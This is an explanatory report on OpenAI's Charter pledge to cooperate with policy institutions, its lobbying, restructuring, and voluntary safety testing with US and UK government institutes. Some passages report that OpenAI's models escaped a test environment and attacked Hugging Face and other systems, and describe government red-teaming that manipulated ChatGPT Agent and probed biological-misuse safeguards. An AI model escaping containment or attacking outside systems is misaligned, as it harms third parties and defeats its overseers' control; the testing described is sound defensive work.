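# OpenAI's lobbying record and its Charter pledge to cooperate with policy institutions

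## What did OpenAI promise in 2018, and does the promise still stand?

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it opened a commercial subsidiary to raise money for its research. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes how the company then became a "capped-profit" hybrid, which limited investors' returns, and in October 2025 a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding papers. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. In June 2026 the company filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). By then it also had a global affairs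 department, which deals with governments and publishes the company's positions on legislation.

*Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's own account, divides the company's history into a research phase, a product phase and a third phase, now beginning, of making advanced AI abundant and affordable. The Charter dates from the research phase, and OpenAI's disputes with legislators over particular bills came later, when it had products to sell and investors to satisfy.

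### The text

OpenAI wrote the Charter as a one-page statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter was new when The Next Web published *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) on April 10. Its principles fall under four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation.

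The Charter's last section opens with the cooperation pledge. "We will actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions", OpenAI wrote, adding that it would "seek to create a global community working together to address AGI's global challenges". It named no partners and set no date. OpenAI was more exact when it promised elsewhere in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The cooperation pledge has no such trigger, so a breach is much harder to identify.

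The Charter also commits OpenAI to providing "public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". In economics, a public good is something that everyone can use and that one person's use does not diminish, such as published research. OpenAI was then publishing most of its work. It expected to publish less as its systems became more dangerous to copy, and wrote that this would make it more important to share "safety, policy, and standards research". In effect, OpenAI offered to tell the public more about how to make such models safe and how to govern them, in exchange for telling it less about how they were built. On that reading, OpenAI has a stronger obligation to share this research in 2026, when it keeps much of its technical work secret, than it had in 2018.

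OpenAI also expected from the start to advocate on policy. In the Charter's section on "technical leadership", it explained that it had to work at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Lobbying therefore does not by itself conflict with the Charter.

### What the pledge meant at the time

On April 18, 2018, about a week after the Charter appeared, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, brought it to Congress in testimony before a House subcommittee on information technology. (He later co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals.) Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, asked for strong channels between policymakers and AI researchers, public money to train students and retrain workers, and government measurement of AI's progress.

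The channels were meant to produce ethical norms. Clark argued, roughly, that traditional controls fit AI badly because software spreads easily, runs on ordinary hardware and has both good and bad uses. For example, a system that finds tumours in x-rays is closely related to systems that can pick out people for surveillance. He thought researchers, companies and officials should therefore first agree on how developers ought to behave. Legislators could then use the settled norms as "templates for law", which would make regulation much easier to write. He also hoped that early agreement would make some regulation unnecessary. He told the subcommittee that research on bias had already pushed companies to correct their systems "without the need for hard laws", and that wider participation would help everyone avoid "reactive regulation".

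So Clark, who presented the Charter to Congress, understood cooperation partly as preparation for law and partly as a substitute for it. None of his recommendations would have placed a binding duty on an AI developer. This is some evidence that the pledge was not a promise to support whatever rules legislators propose, but it is limited evidence. Clark was one official speaking at one hearing, and OpenAI drew up the Charter over two years with comments from many people inside and outside the organisation.

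His practical proposals were modest. He wanted more meetings with congressional staff and with agencies drawing up AI plans, and he offered to run a workshop in Washington on malicious uses of AI. The workshop was meant to help researchers and legislators inform each other, with legislators passing on their constituents' worries so that researchers could take account of them. He cited a report on malicious uses, which OpenAI had published with outside researchers two months earlier, as an example of joint work.

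Clark wanted the government to judge AI for itself. He told the subcommittee that officials would get a more accurate view by studying the subject than by relying on well-meaning witnesses like him. He suggested making one agency the leading measurer of AI and thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology might suit. The institute now houses CAISI, the federal centre that tests the most capable general-purpose AI models. Clark also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote more than 700 reports for Congress between 1972 and 1995.

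The testimony also hints at whom Clark counted as a partner. Speaking to Congress for OpenAI in 2018, he cited AI Now's work as an example of useful work. AI Now is a research institute that studies the social effects of algorithms and had worked with the communities they affect. It also published Lévesque's critical 2026 study, which concludes that the leading AI companies put money first when it conflicts with their mission.

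Clark enclosed the Charter's full text because, he said, he wanted it to become easier and more acceptable for private companies to "publicly commit themselves to standards" that match the technology's impact. OpenAI thus presented its principles to legislators as a commitment that others could hold it to.

### The principles of 2026

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, and the cooperation passage matched the copy that Clark had given to Congress. By that time, however, a second statement of principles stood next to it. On April 26, 2026, Altman, in *Our principles* (2026), listed five that "guide our work". Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and his five are:

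- democratization, or resisting the concentration of power in a few hands
- empowerment, or helping people to achieve their own goals
- universal prosperity
- resilience, or working with others against the new risks that AI brings
- adaptability, or changing position as OpenAI learns more

Altman discusses cooperation mainly under resilience. He wrote that OpenAI will work with "other companies, ecosystems, governments, and society" to deal with new risks. He also expected that OpenAI would at times need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious problems before going further with its work.

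Altman's statement is stronger than the Charter in some respects. It names governments and international agencies, while the Charter mentions only "policy institutions", and it connects collaboration with the possibility of holding back development. Under democratization, Altman added that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone. The Charter has no equivalent to this principle, which bears directly on how a laboratory ought to treat legislatures.

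Other parts are weaker. The 2018 sentence is a standing promise to cooperate actively, while Altman's sentence about governments and agencies is a forecast that the need will arise from time to time. The April text no longer mentions research institutions or the global community by name. It also contains no commitment to share safety, policy or standards research, which OpenAI offered in the Charter to compensate for declining openness.

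Altman neither mentioned the Charter nor withdrew it when he published the new principles in April. In the same text he promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", and repealing the Charter unannounced would have broken that promise on the day he made it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, a comparison for the broadcaster Euronews, nonetheless treated the new principles as a replacement for the old ones and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That reading is understandable, because the April text leaves out that commitment.

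OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring also gives a legal reason to think the Charter survives. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, attached conditions to the restructuring. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, lists a condition that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. In a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". Disputes under the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, so OpenAI could not have dropped the Charter merely by announcing it.

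How much protection this gives is less certain. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition critical of the restructuring, welcomed the Charter's inclusion in the terms but pointed out that the company's certificate of incorporation does not contain the Charter's commitments. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office had called the inclusion one of the "key concessions". OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but the memorandum has no matching rule for a change to the Charter. Since the only parties to the memorandum are OpenAI and the attorney general, a think tank or campaign group that felt shut out would have no obvious way to enforce the pledge.

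On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain regretted that this rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which commerce and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. It is unclear whether a letter to a governor about an AI safety bill counts as a "safety and security" issue. In its later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The coalition still treated the Charter as binding in September 2026, and it asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission to confirm the promise to assist a safer rival.

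OpenAI now uses the newer text in its policy work. Its June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) opens with the five principles, presents them as the guide to its policy engagement, and does not mention the Charter. The cooperation pledge still stands as a published commitment with some legal backing from two states, but OpenAI's policy staff no longer cite it when they explain their work.

OpenAI has continued to issue statements of this kind. On November 30, 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, including limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

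### How a company influences law

Lobbying means trying directly to influence officials' decisions on laws or rules, for example by meeting them, writing to them or proposing wording. It is legal in the European Union and the United States, and companies in every large industry do it. How it works depends on who writes the law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then amend it and must agree on a final text. A company can lobby all three, and changing a few words in a definition may determine whether its products fall under the strictest rules. After the vote, the Commission still has to issue guidelines and codes that spell out what the law requires in practice.

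In California, as in most US states, a legislator introduces a bill, committees in two chambers revise it, and both chambers vote. The governor then signs or vetoes it. Companies testify in committee, negotiate amendments with the bill's author, and send public letters of support or opposition. A letter to the governor can matter a good deal because one person decides at that stage.

Bills in Congress follow a similar path, with the president in the governor's place. Under the US Constitution, however, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress may bar the states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. A company that dislikes the laws of several states can therefore ask Congress to override them all at once.

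OpenAI's web page *Our approach to public policy* lists partnerships with governments and labour unions, direct lobbying, memberships of other organisations, political action committees and 501(c)(4) organisations as ways the company engages in policy. A political action committee raises money to spend on elections. One kind, the super PAC, may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work, generally without disclosing its donors to the public. OpenAI says its engagement is meant to help policymakers understand the technology and to shape "policies that advance our mission".

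### The main episodes

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter, and Clark presents it to Congress.
- 2022–2023: OpenAI lobbies EU officials on the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.
- July 2023: OpenAI joins other developers in voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- August 2024: OpenAI agrees to let the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, test its models. It also opposes SB 1047, a California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes in September.
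- February 2025: Before a summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reports on the voluntary commitments it made at earlier summits.
- March 2025: OpenAI asks the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws.
- July 2025: OpenAI announces that it will sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.
- August 2025: Leading the Future, a super PAC with backing from Brockman, begins work.
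- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a California law on transparency for frontier AI developers.
- 2025: In its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI serves subpoenas on nonprofit critics who are not parties to the case.
- June 2026: OpenAI endorses three state safety laws and calls for mandatory federal testing of the most capable models.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Afterwards it writes to Newsom in favour of stricter rules under SB 53, as the critical review *OpenAI Report Card* records.
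- September 2026: Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, describes several weeks of safety talks with Anthropic and Google in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).
- November 2026: OpenAI announces, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside research groups will assess its models and safeguards from within the company.

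## What would count as keeping the promise?

The cooperation pledge is so open-ended that two people can agree on every fact about a letter OpenAI sent to a governor and still disagree about whether sending it broke the pledge. Usually they disagree about what "cooperate" means or who the "policy institutions" are.

### Three readings of "cooperate"

On a narrow reading, OpenAI promised to share what it knows. The Charter's offer to share safety, policy and standards research, which comes straight after the pledge, supports this reading. OpenAI would break such a promise by withholding research that regulators need or by misleading them about its models. Keeping a model's design secret would not be a breach, since the Charter allowed for that. Lobbying hardly matters here unless the company gives officials a false or partial picture, which is a common worry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune"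 Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts conducted in early 2024. In nine of them, experts said that companies influence policy by managing information, usually by withholding important facts about their systems.

On a procedural reading, OpenAI promised to deal openly and in good faith with the people who make and study policy. It may oppose any policy, but it must give its real reasons and must not tell officials one thing and the public another. *Deliberative Lobbying* (Lock and Seele, 2016) proposes a similar standard for companies in general. It treats discourse, transparency and accountability as the minimum that keeps a company's political activity from contradicting its claims to social responsibility.

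On a substantive reading, OpenAI promised to support binding rules that serve the public even when they cost it money. The pledge does not mention rules, so this reading relies on the rest of the Charter, where OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit. A more general argument also supports it. Lyon, in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, starts from the view that competitive markets justify the pursuit of profit because they turn it into public benefit. Where markets fail, for example because a company does not pay for the harm it does to others, that justification no longer holds, and the company arguably has a responsibility not to use its political influence to make the failure worse. A model that could injure people who never bought it looks like such a case, so on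 this reading its developer would break the promise by fighting a sound testing rule because of the expense.

The procedural reading fits the sentence best. Cooperating actively with someone takes more than sending them research papers, but people often cooperate without agreeing on the result. Clark's hope in 2018 that early cooperation would make some regulation unnecessary also counts against the substantive reading. That reading is still worth considering because OpenAI claims a mission that ordinary companies do not, but a critic who relies on it has to show that the rule in question was a good one.

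How an organization lobbies is hard to separate fully from what it lobbies for. *Lobbying and the responsible firm* defines responsible lobbying partly by its content, which must promote social good through public policy, and partly by its process, which must meet ethical standards that everyone involved can accept. The consultancy Carnstone tried to judge lobbying by process alone in *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), which holds companies and campaign groups to the same standards whatever their cause. But the framework's first principle is that responsible lobbying is never inconsistent with the public interest, so applying it still requires judging what the lobbying is for.

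### Who the policy institutions are

The Charter refers to "other research and policy institutions", and the word "other" implies that OpenAI is one of them. OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory in 2018, so the phrase most naturally suggests universities, think tanks and similar laboratories. Legislatures and agencies fit less well because OpenAI does not make law, but it would be odder to exclude them, since they decide policy and Clark himself took the pledge to Congress.

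Scholars of lobbying tend to define its targets broadly. *Lobbying and the responsible firm* counts anyone with the power to substantially influence policy as a target, not only people who hold government office. Wei and colleagues separate policymakers, such as legislatures, agencies, courts and their staff, from intermediaries who influence them, such as academics, think tanks and the media. A company can try to influence either group.

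Advocacy nonprofits are the difficult case because they study rules but also campaign, sometimes against OpenAI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that might help. An honest broker brings evidence that widens policymakers' options, while an issue advocate brings evidence that narrows them towards one policy. Perhaps OpenAI owes cooperation only to honest brokers.

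Evidence from Tran and colleagues makes it hard to exclude advocacy groups on that ground. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses supplied less evidence overall, while those from civil society groups, universities and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources. If an organization counts as a policy institution because it supplies research to officials, advocacy groups as a class have a better claim than companies do. Letting OpenAI decide which of its critics are honest would also be awkward.

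A workable definition is a body that makes, applies or studies public rules. That takes in a nonprofit that analyses bills, but not one that only runs advertisements. The choice matters a good deal for the record:

- If only agencies count, the main evidence is OpenAI's testing agreements with governments.
- Once legislatures count, the EU AI Act, the California bills and the requests for federal preemption become relevant. Political spending does too, because it helps to decide who sits in a legislature.
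- If advocacy nonprofits count, OpenAI's treatment of its critics is direct evidence about the pledge.

On the procedural reading, that last item matters even if nonprofits don't count as policy institutions. Legislatures depend on outsiders who are willing to testify, so a company that frightened them off would damage the legislatures' work.

### Is opposing a bill a failure to cooperate?

A defender of OpenAI can reply that opposing bills is a normal part of working with a legislature. Committees invite companies to hearings because they want to know what is wrong with a draft, and a company that kept quiet about a real flaw would be cooperating less. Wei and colleagues accept much of this, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators technical knowledge they lack.

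Voluntary guidelines for multinational companies from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, protect the same freedom. The OECD (2023) asks companies in the current edition to lobby with transparency and integrity and not to seek exemptions that the law does not provide for, but adds in its commentary that they keep the right to seek changes in the law itself.

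Opposing a bill does not by itself break the pledge on the narrow or procedural reading, and on the substantive reading it does so only if the bill deserved support. But it also matters whether the company argues honestly and whether the changes it seeks would help everyone or only itself. Research on regulatory capture is largely about where legitimate influence ends.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms favour strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which industry obtains weak rules or none. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this second case. So a company's support for regulation proves no more about its good faith than its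 opposition does.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know turn to the dominant companies for advice, and those companies have a stake in the answer.

Capture has two defects as a test of whether a company kept its promise, though. It requires a bad outcome, so the test would miss a company that lobbied deceitfully and lost. It also requires agreement about the public interest, and the experts suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation. In early 2024, most of them did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

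Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, look at methods, so they don't need to show a bad outcome. They list 27 mechanisms that enable capture, including private meetings, political contributions and retaliation against whistleblowers or regulators, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list also includes ordinary lobbying, so an entry does not show bad faith, and they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. The list is best used as a guide to conduct worth examining.

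### An invented example

Suppose a state committee is drafting a bill that would make AI developers pay for outside safety tests before they release a powerful model. A company that sells such a model answers every question the committee sends and lends it two engineers for a week. The company then proposes two amendments. One corrects a definition that would have accidentally covered hospital software. The other exempts any model that customers can reach only through the developer's own servers, which is how the company sells its product.

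On the narrow reading the company has kept its promise, and generously, provided that its answers were true. The exemption is beside the point.

On the procedural reading, the answer depends on how the company seeks the amendment. If it files the amendment publicly, admits that its own product would benefit, and argues that it can immediately switch off a faulty model on its own servers, it has cooperated, because legislators can weigh the argument and reject it. It has failed to cooperate if it privately gives the wording to one friendly staff member while its chief executive tells reporters that he welcomes the bill.

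On the substantive reading, the hospital correction is harmless, but the exemption is probably a breach, because it would free the company's own powerful model from testing and leave the public exposed to the risk. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that capture could take the form of an exemption for particular companies. The company might still have a defence if a federal agency already tested the same models to the same standard, because the exemption would then avoid duplicate work without making anyone less safe.

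The OECD guidelines do not settle the case. A company that asks for an exemption in an unfinished bill is seeking both an exemption and a change in the law. The full commentary (OECD Watch, *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 6*) also accepts that some exemptions serve legitimate public policy. The company's reasons therefore matter more than the form of its request.

### Five tests

The example turns on a handful of facts that outsiders can look for in real episodes:

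1. Engagement: did the company take part when policymakers asked?
2. Consistency: did its private requests match its public statements?
3. Burden: did its requests add to its own duties or reduce them?
4. Alternative: did it offer something that policymakers could actually enact?
5. Openness to others: did it leave other people free to take part?

On the narrow reading, only engagement matters much. The procedural reading adds consistency and openness to others, and the substantive reading adds burden and the alternative. A serious failure on one of these five tests can outweigh easy passes on others, so passing three of them is not enough to keep the promise.

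It is fair to expect engagement from a company that promised to cooperate "actively", but this is also the easiest test for a rich company to pass. Wei and colleagues report that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that high-level European Commission members held in 2023. Taking part also doesn't show which direction a company is pushing in. Lyon argues that a company that joins a voluntary standards body may be driving the body's standards down.

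Consistency between a company's public statements and its lobbying has wide support among people who write standards for lobbying. The *Erb Principles for Corporate Political Responsibility* (2022), published by the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, ask firms to strive to align their political activity with their stated values and commitments. The test is fair because a company chooses its own public statements. It also addresses a real problem, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. There is some evidence that companies' conduct can match their commitments. In *Responsible Lobbyists?* (2023), Favotto, Kollman and McMillan studied corporate testimony to the UK Parliament. According to Lyon's summary, companies with better reputations for social responsibility were more likely to support state regulation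 and gave more sophisticated reasons for their positions. Testimony is public, however, so the finding is little evidence of what companies ask for in private.

Outsiders rarely see those requests. Lyon cites an estimate that "shadow lobbying" in the United States, by people who call themselves advisers and so avoid the disclosure rules, may be as large as disclosed lobbying. If an episode has no known contradiction, that may only be because no documents leaked. A company that opposes every rule and says so openly would also pass the test.

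The burden criterion concerns whose costs a request would change. A company that asks for a duty it would rather not have gives better evidence of good faith than one that asks for relief. But a lighter duty can be sensible, as with the duplicate tests above, and a heavier one can be self-serving. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up. So it helps to know what the company was already doing and what the rule would cost its rivals. An economist told Wei and colleagues, however, that regulatory barriers to entry are irrelevant in AI when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

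The alternative test separates a company that wants a better law from one that wants no law. Legislators can vote on specific wording if it arrives in time and they have the power to pass it, but they can do little with a general statement that another approach would be better. A company may also offer a substitute to stop something stronger. Birhane and colleagues include policy substitution and legal preemption among the tobacco industry's tactics. An alternative deserves credit only if it would do a comparable job and had a realistic chance of passing, though judging that chance is often guesswork.

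OpenAI said it wanted a "community", which implies openness to others. The OECD asks companies not to retaliate against people or groups who investigate or raise concerns about their products. Carnstone goes further and asks them not to spend so much on lobbying that they crowd out other interests. Bitonti's *Designing Deliberative Lobbying* argues that disclosure does little about unequal power or narrow representation, and proposes a register of interested parties and a public platform where they and policymakers exchange arguments. Only governments could set those up, so it would be unfair to blame a company for their absence.

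Reprisals can be hard to identify because companies have a right to sue, and a lawsuit may be both a genuine claim and a heavy burden on a critic. A company's demands for material from people outside the dispute, and whether it needs that material to make its case, are better evidence of whether it is retaliating than the lawsuit itself.

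## What has OpenAI agreed to do with governments on safety and testing?

OpenAI has made voluntary safety agreements with the American and British governments since 2023, and officials of both countries have tested its models, sometimes before release. This is the best evidence that the company kept its cooperation pledge. OpenAI took part when governments asked, and it repaired faults that the testers found. However, none of the agreements carries a penalty for breaking it, so they depend on OpenAI's willingness to keep honouring them.

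### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies made eight commitments to the White House. They would test new models before release, partly through outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and with one another. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research harm to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The White House called these promises "an important first step" in the document, which is reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023).

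The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, as Tim Fist pointed out in his annotations for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). OpenAI could therefore release systems as capable as GPT-4, its strongest at the time, without running any of the promised tests. The White House gained no right to examine models itself. The commitments also didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. The companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

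OpenAI made a second set of promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. It and 15 other organisations, including developers from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework describes the severe risks a company's models might create and what the company will do about them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its severe risks to an acceptable level. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

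The Seoul promise is easier to check than most of the White House ones because it had a deadline and anyone could see whether a company had published its framework. OpenAI reported on its own compliance in February 2025. But each company wrote its own framework and largely decided which risks were acceptable, and no government gained access to a model. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had written a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the commitments and added, in remarks that Tech Monitor published, that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. OpenAI has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which is backed by a binding law.

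### How well OpenAI kept its White House commitments

The White House set up no system to monitor the 2023 commitments, so researchers did some of the checking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the White House text, and looked for evidence to justify a yes in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

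OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had signed a year after OpenAI, came last with 13%. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one point, which means little because the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. Its lead over the typical signatory is much too large for that disagreement to explain.

OpenAI did not earn the points for having a programme to detect insider threats, reporting its models' limitations and suitable uses, empowering its trust and safety teams, or helping citizens understand AI. No company earned the last of these. OpenAI earned two out of three points for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

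The score mostly measures what companies disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting had obliged them to publish evidence of what they did, so a company that kept its other commitments without publishing evidence would score badly. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was doing something else that contradicted it. They found some commitments so vague that they questioned whether such promises mean anything. They also could not tell whether a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments or would have done the same things anyway.

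Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with government, because both had signed agreements letting a federal institute examine their models. They did not count testimony to Congress or membership of the institute's industry consortium, which every signatory had joined. This was a sensible standard, but it rewarded OpenAI for granting access on paper, and the value of that access depends on the testing.

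Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier check in which MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year. Six replied, and the magazine found more evidence of technical work, such as testing and watermarking, than of progress on sharing information or reporting to the public.

### What government testers have seen

Britain obtained a promise of access before the United States did. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the new UK AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, test their models before deployment. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet provided access, according to Computer Weekly. This is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular, but it suggests that summit promises may achieve little until someone works out the practical terms.

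On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and research how to evaluate the models' abilities and risks. The US and British institutes would together suggest safety improvements to the companies.

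NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, did not announce a minimum period of access before a release or any power to delay one. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). If OpenAI had stopped supplying models, the institute could have said so publicly but could not have forced the company to resume.

OpenAI gave the American and British institutes access to o1, a model designed to reason at length before it answers, so they could test it before deployment. The institutes published a joint evaluation in December 2024, within four months of OpenAI's agreement with the American institute. The published evaluation gives outsiders some evidence that testing took place, which a memorandum alone cannot.

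OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) gives the fullest description of the work. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security weaknesses. CAISI's staff first thought that other protections would prevent an attacker from exploiting them, but later combined them with a technique for manipulating the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

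CAISI staff used their early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. The episode is stronger evidence for continued access than for testing before release, because customers apparently already had the product when CAISI found the weaknesses.

UK AISI worked on a different problem, the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to help make biological weapons. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave its testers:

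- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations for misuse
- the option of having particular defences switched off, so that they could test the others separately

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and further training of its filters. By the end, according to OpenAI, the testers considered the safeguards substantially stronger. They could still find attacks that got past the whole system, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms.

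OpenAI wrote this account and chose what to include. It did not say how many of the British reports it had resolved, or whether it had rejected any advice. Both agencies have nonetheless vouched for the work. NIST cited "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's research, and the UK AI Security Institute said it was pleased that OpenAI and Anthropic had shared what they learned. The British institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help the companies secure their systems.

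This is active cooperation. OpenAI let officials study parts of its systems that customers don't see, assigned engineers to help them, and published enough about the results for other developers to learn from. Publishing also fits the Charter's offer to share safety research. The work took staff time and caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but it also gave the company free expert help with products it was selling. The 2025 account doesn't describe any government finding that called for OpenAI to postpone a profitable release, which would be a harder test of its cooperation.

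Besides supporting British testing, OpenAI backs UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on keeping advanced AI reliable and controllable. In a statement carried by Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the company argued that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different assumptions. The project is close to the cooperation with other research institutions that the Charter describes.

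### Early access and the accord of 2026

The Trump administration kept testing voluntary but gave it a more definite schedule. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order setting up federal review of the most capable models. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pressed for 14. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for the earlier version because he feared it would slow American companies down. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had described the arrangement as a voluntary collaboration with participating companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has since asked for federal legislation to strengthen CAISI.

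On September 29, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories agreed on. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

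The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

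On the same day, according to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-policing might not be enough, because an internal team like the one in the accord would help only if executives listened to it. That is presumably why the plan also includes outside auditors and independent directors.

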